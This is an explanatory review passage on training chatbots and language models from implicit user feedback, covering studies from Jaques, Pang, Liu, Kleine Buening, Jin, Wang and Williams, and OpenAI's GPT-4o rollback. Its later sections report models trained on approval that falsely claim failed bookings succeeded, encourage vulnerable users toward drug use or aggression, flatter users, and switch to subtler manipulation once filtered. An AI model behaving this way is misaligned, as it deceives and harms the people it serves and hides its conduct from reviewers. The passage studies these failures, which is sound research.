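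Jaques and colleagues blame the lower ratings on repetition. They suspect that with so little data, the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the logs. The ratings partly support this explanation. The largest gap between the pretrained model and the better KL bot was in diversity (4.05 versus 2.65), which accounts for a little over a third of the difference in their totals, but the KL bot also did worse on the other four questions. Among the bots trained on one signal, the one rewarded for not repeating itself had the highest total (15.48), and that reward doesn't depend on the user's reaction.

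They also concede that their rewards probably do not capture everything that makes a conversation good. They observed that the trained bots became more polite, cheerful and supportive, especially the bot trained to make people laugh. This suggests one problem with the rewards, since people usually answer a kind remark kindly even when the conversation bores them. A thank-you after "have a great day" scores well on sentiment but may reflect good manners more than satisfaction.

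### Signals from a deployed chatbot

Pang and colleagues used far more data, with 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot gave to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023 and as many messages from users. For each signal, they labeled a reply "good" or "bad" according to what the user did next, such as writing at least 20 words or expressing joy. They trained a classifier to predict this label from the conversation up to and including the reply.

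They did not use reinforcement learning. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the best predicted reaction. Since every candidate came from the original model, this kept the language plausible, much as a KL penalty would. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies in 200 conversations, and a language model checked both for undesirable content:

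| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over ordinary replies (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

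The leads for 20-word answers and for joy were statistically significant. Part of each lead probably came from choosing among 20 candidates, since picking the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a 3-point lead. In direct comparisons with those replies, the leads shrank to 7.5 points for 20-word answers and 4 for joy.

Choosing replies that kept users talking made the replies more controversial but no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking people into answering again. The signal for 20-word answers produced the replies that crowdworkers liked best, but also more unfriendly ones. A long answer can be a sign of interest or a tirade. The increase in unfriendly replies was only seven out of 200, so it could be due to chance. The joy signal did well on both counts, but the crowdworkers' instructions defined a good reply as sensible,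 engaging and friendly, which favors a cheerful bot.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns a conversation would last, but gave up when their classifiers stayed below 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A single reply may have little influence on when someone leaves, which could also explain why conversation length had failed Jaques and colleagues' test.

These results are better than those of Jaques and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the signals alone. Pang and colleagues used a much larger model, BlenderBot, and about 70 times as many recorded exchanges, and their crowdworkers judged single replies instead of talking to the bot. Choosing among 20 candidates also gives a system little room to exploit a faulty signal. Pang and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning on the same signals might need safeguards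 against reward gaming, a problem that became more pressing when developers began training later language models on users' reactions.

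## Training language models on users' reactions, and the incentive to manipulate them

People who use a large language model for real work often explain in their next message what was wrong with its last answer. Someone who asked for a chart might reply, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Such messages are more deliberate than a laugh, but they still count as implicit feedback because people write them to get a better answer, not to train the model.

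Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. People on LMSYS mostly test and compare chatbots, while WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. More than half of the labeled messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing, and they seldom praised an answer.

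Praise was sometimes a misleading training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around a model's safety training and praised the model to encourage it. A model trained to repeat whatever earns praise could learn to comply with such requests. In WildChat, though, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so how useful praise is for training depends on who is using the system and why.

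Liu and colleagues then tried two ways of training on feedback. The first used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, making praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 3.09 to 5.08. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench (6.09 to 6.15) and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

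The second way used the content of complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the criticized replies, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and the smaller models trained on the rewrites:

| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
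| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

When the complaint was used, MT-Bench scores rose in three of four comparisons and WildBench scores fell in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. A rewrite may also satisfy a request that the user had not yet made, such as adding a label to the y-axis, which the next person may not want.

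Noise probably contributed too. GPT-4o-mini also picked out the feedback for training, and on the hand-labeled conversations it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The results may not hold for current models, because Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and many of the chatbots in the logs date from 2023.

### Learning from what a complaint says

A newer method needs no separate model to rewrite or rate replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. Their method compares the probability that the model gives each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) with and without the complaint in view:

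Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, yᵢ is the reply's i-th token, o is the user's next message, and π is the probability the model assigns. Training makes the token more likely in similar conversations if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

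| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 70% | 77% | +0.10 |
| , (comma) | 40% | 2% | −3.00 |
| water | 60% | 45% | −0.29 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped, and the word "YES" gets a small reward. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole reply, including the part that was right. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would have been nearly equal and the model would have learned almost nothing.

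Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection selected for user feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on math and coding. When the researchers chose conversations at random, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on math and coding.

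The method also adapted quickly to individuals. After the model had trained on 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. But another language model played both the user and the judge, and real people are unlikely to state their preferences so consistently.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tried two methods that both start by summarizing a user's past conversations as a list of preferences. In the first, a model rewrites a poor answer using the user's follow-up message, then is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second doesn't need a follow-up. The model writes 64 candidate answers, a reward model scores them using the user's preferences, and the model is trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

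They tested Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat conversations that they had held out from training. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would have preferred its answer to the one ChatGPT originally gave:

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% |
| Rewrites using the follow-up | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 47.9% |
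| Rewards that use the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites or rewards of any kind. The follow-up added about six points and the user's history about three. Ten human participants also preferred the trained models to the untrained one, choosing models trained on rewrites in 72.6% of comparisons and models trained on rewards in 74.0%, but this test did not measure the contribution of user feedback separately.

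The rewriting method also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to remove low-quality examples, including any rewrite that scored lower than the original. Without this filtering, the gain on the WildChat test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4, so users' feedback was useful mainly when the system had another way to judge whether to follow it.

### Silence as missing data

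Many satisfied users give no sign of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, take copying an answer as their example. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and also bother to act:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if they like it, and T is 1 if they are inclined to act. When Y is 0, the user may have disliked the answer or had no use for a copy.

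Suppose that users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, perhaps to paste into a document, but only one in twenty of the casual replies they like:

| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Liked and copied | 300 | 30 |
| Liked but not copied | 300 | 570 |
| Disliked | 400 | 400 |

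A system that counted every uncopied answer as a failure would rate the factual answers as ten times as good. Dividing each copy rate by the chance of acting corrects this, since 30% / 50% and 3% / 5% both equal 60%.

In practice, the system does not know how likely users are to act, so Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate the chance that a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user acts. They prove that the method is unbiased if both estimates are correct, but data on copying alone cannot guarantee that they are. For example, users would copy 3% of answers if they liked 60% and copied one in twenty of those, or if they liked 6% and copied half of those.

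To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and hid some of the positive ones, as if those users had not bothered to act. Treating every missing rating as negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. The new method explained 31%, 52% and 79%, slightly more than the best existing methods. The researchers did not test it on real copying, which can have other motives, such as showing a friend how bad an answer is.

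### A reaction as evidence and as a target

Correcting for silence helps a system interpret the reactions it has recorded. Whether those reactions keep tracking what people want during training depends partly on how the system uses them. It can treat a reaction as evidence about a hidden goal, as EMPATHIC's taxi did with nods, or it can make the reaction itself the goal:

- **Evidence:** choose the action a that maximizes E[Rᴴ(a) | past reactions]
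- **Target:** choose the action a that maximizes E[s(x) | a]

Rᴴ is what the person wants, x is the reaction that the action will cause, and s(x) is a score for how positive that reaction is. The first rule gives no value to a thank-you in itself. Only the second rule directly rewards the system for changing the person, so a lie scores higher than the truth if it draws a warmer thank-you.

The first rule is still unsafe if the system has a poor model of why people react. Suppose a booking assistant fails to reserve a table and doesn't know whether its user wants to hear about failures or would rather hear good news even if it's false. It initially gives each possibility a 50% probability. It tells the user that the booking succeeded, and the user thanks it.

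Suppose the assistant assumes that people say thank you 90% of the time when they get what they want and 20% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, one thank-you for a false report raises the probability that this user prefers good news even when it is false from 50% to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. The assistant will go on lying, even though its objective isn't to collect thanks. A better model would account for the fact that a user who can't see the failure will say thank you whether or not they prefer false good news. The probability would then stay at 50%, and the assistant would have no reason to think that the user wanted to be lied to.

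The method that compares token probabilities has a similar weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their training signal reflects the user's hidden reward under idealized assumptions, including that the model's inferences from the follow-up message are correct. They warn that follow-ups could also reward evasive or misleading replies, and that the method does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

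### What happened when approval was the target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained to maximize user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like it had in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and less like it had in the worst-rated sixteenth.

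They ran this in four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use | Encourage the user to give in |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
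| A political question hints at the user's own opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced this to 2% of users and gave the model notes on each user's history and character. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable 2% and to treat everyone else normally. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model offered to help the user with "independent" traits find the causes of his anger. It told the user with "gullible" traits that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

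Such behavior would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests did not detect it either. On one benchmark for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), where higher scores are worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training on users of whom 2% were vulnerable.

The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, but it lowered the sycophancy score to 0.06, which made the model look safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and instead talked users out of booking. One user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned worrying about subtitles, and the model suggested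 watching a trailer first. This kind of manipulation would be harder for a reviewer to recognize than a false confirmation.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The simulated users also gave ratings, which are explicit feedback, so the results apply to unprompted reactions only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for deception, because a smile or a thank-you, like a rating, depends on what the person believes has happened. The analogy is weaker where reactions are too noisy for a model to learn which users it can exploit.

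Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of the companies, Chai Research, had described training its chatbots to increase engagement, which is an implicit signal. The researchers think training on user feedback could have contributed to these cases, but they did not have the evidence to establish it.

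### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described a failure with real users in more detail. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account cannot show how much of the problem the ratings caused. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback"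 and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Users' preferences also helped the update pass its final checks. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. In such trials, the company looks at both explicit and implicit feedback, including ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' response. It now says it will block a release over concerns about a model's behavior even when user trials look good.
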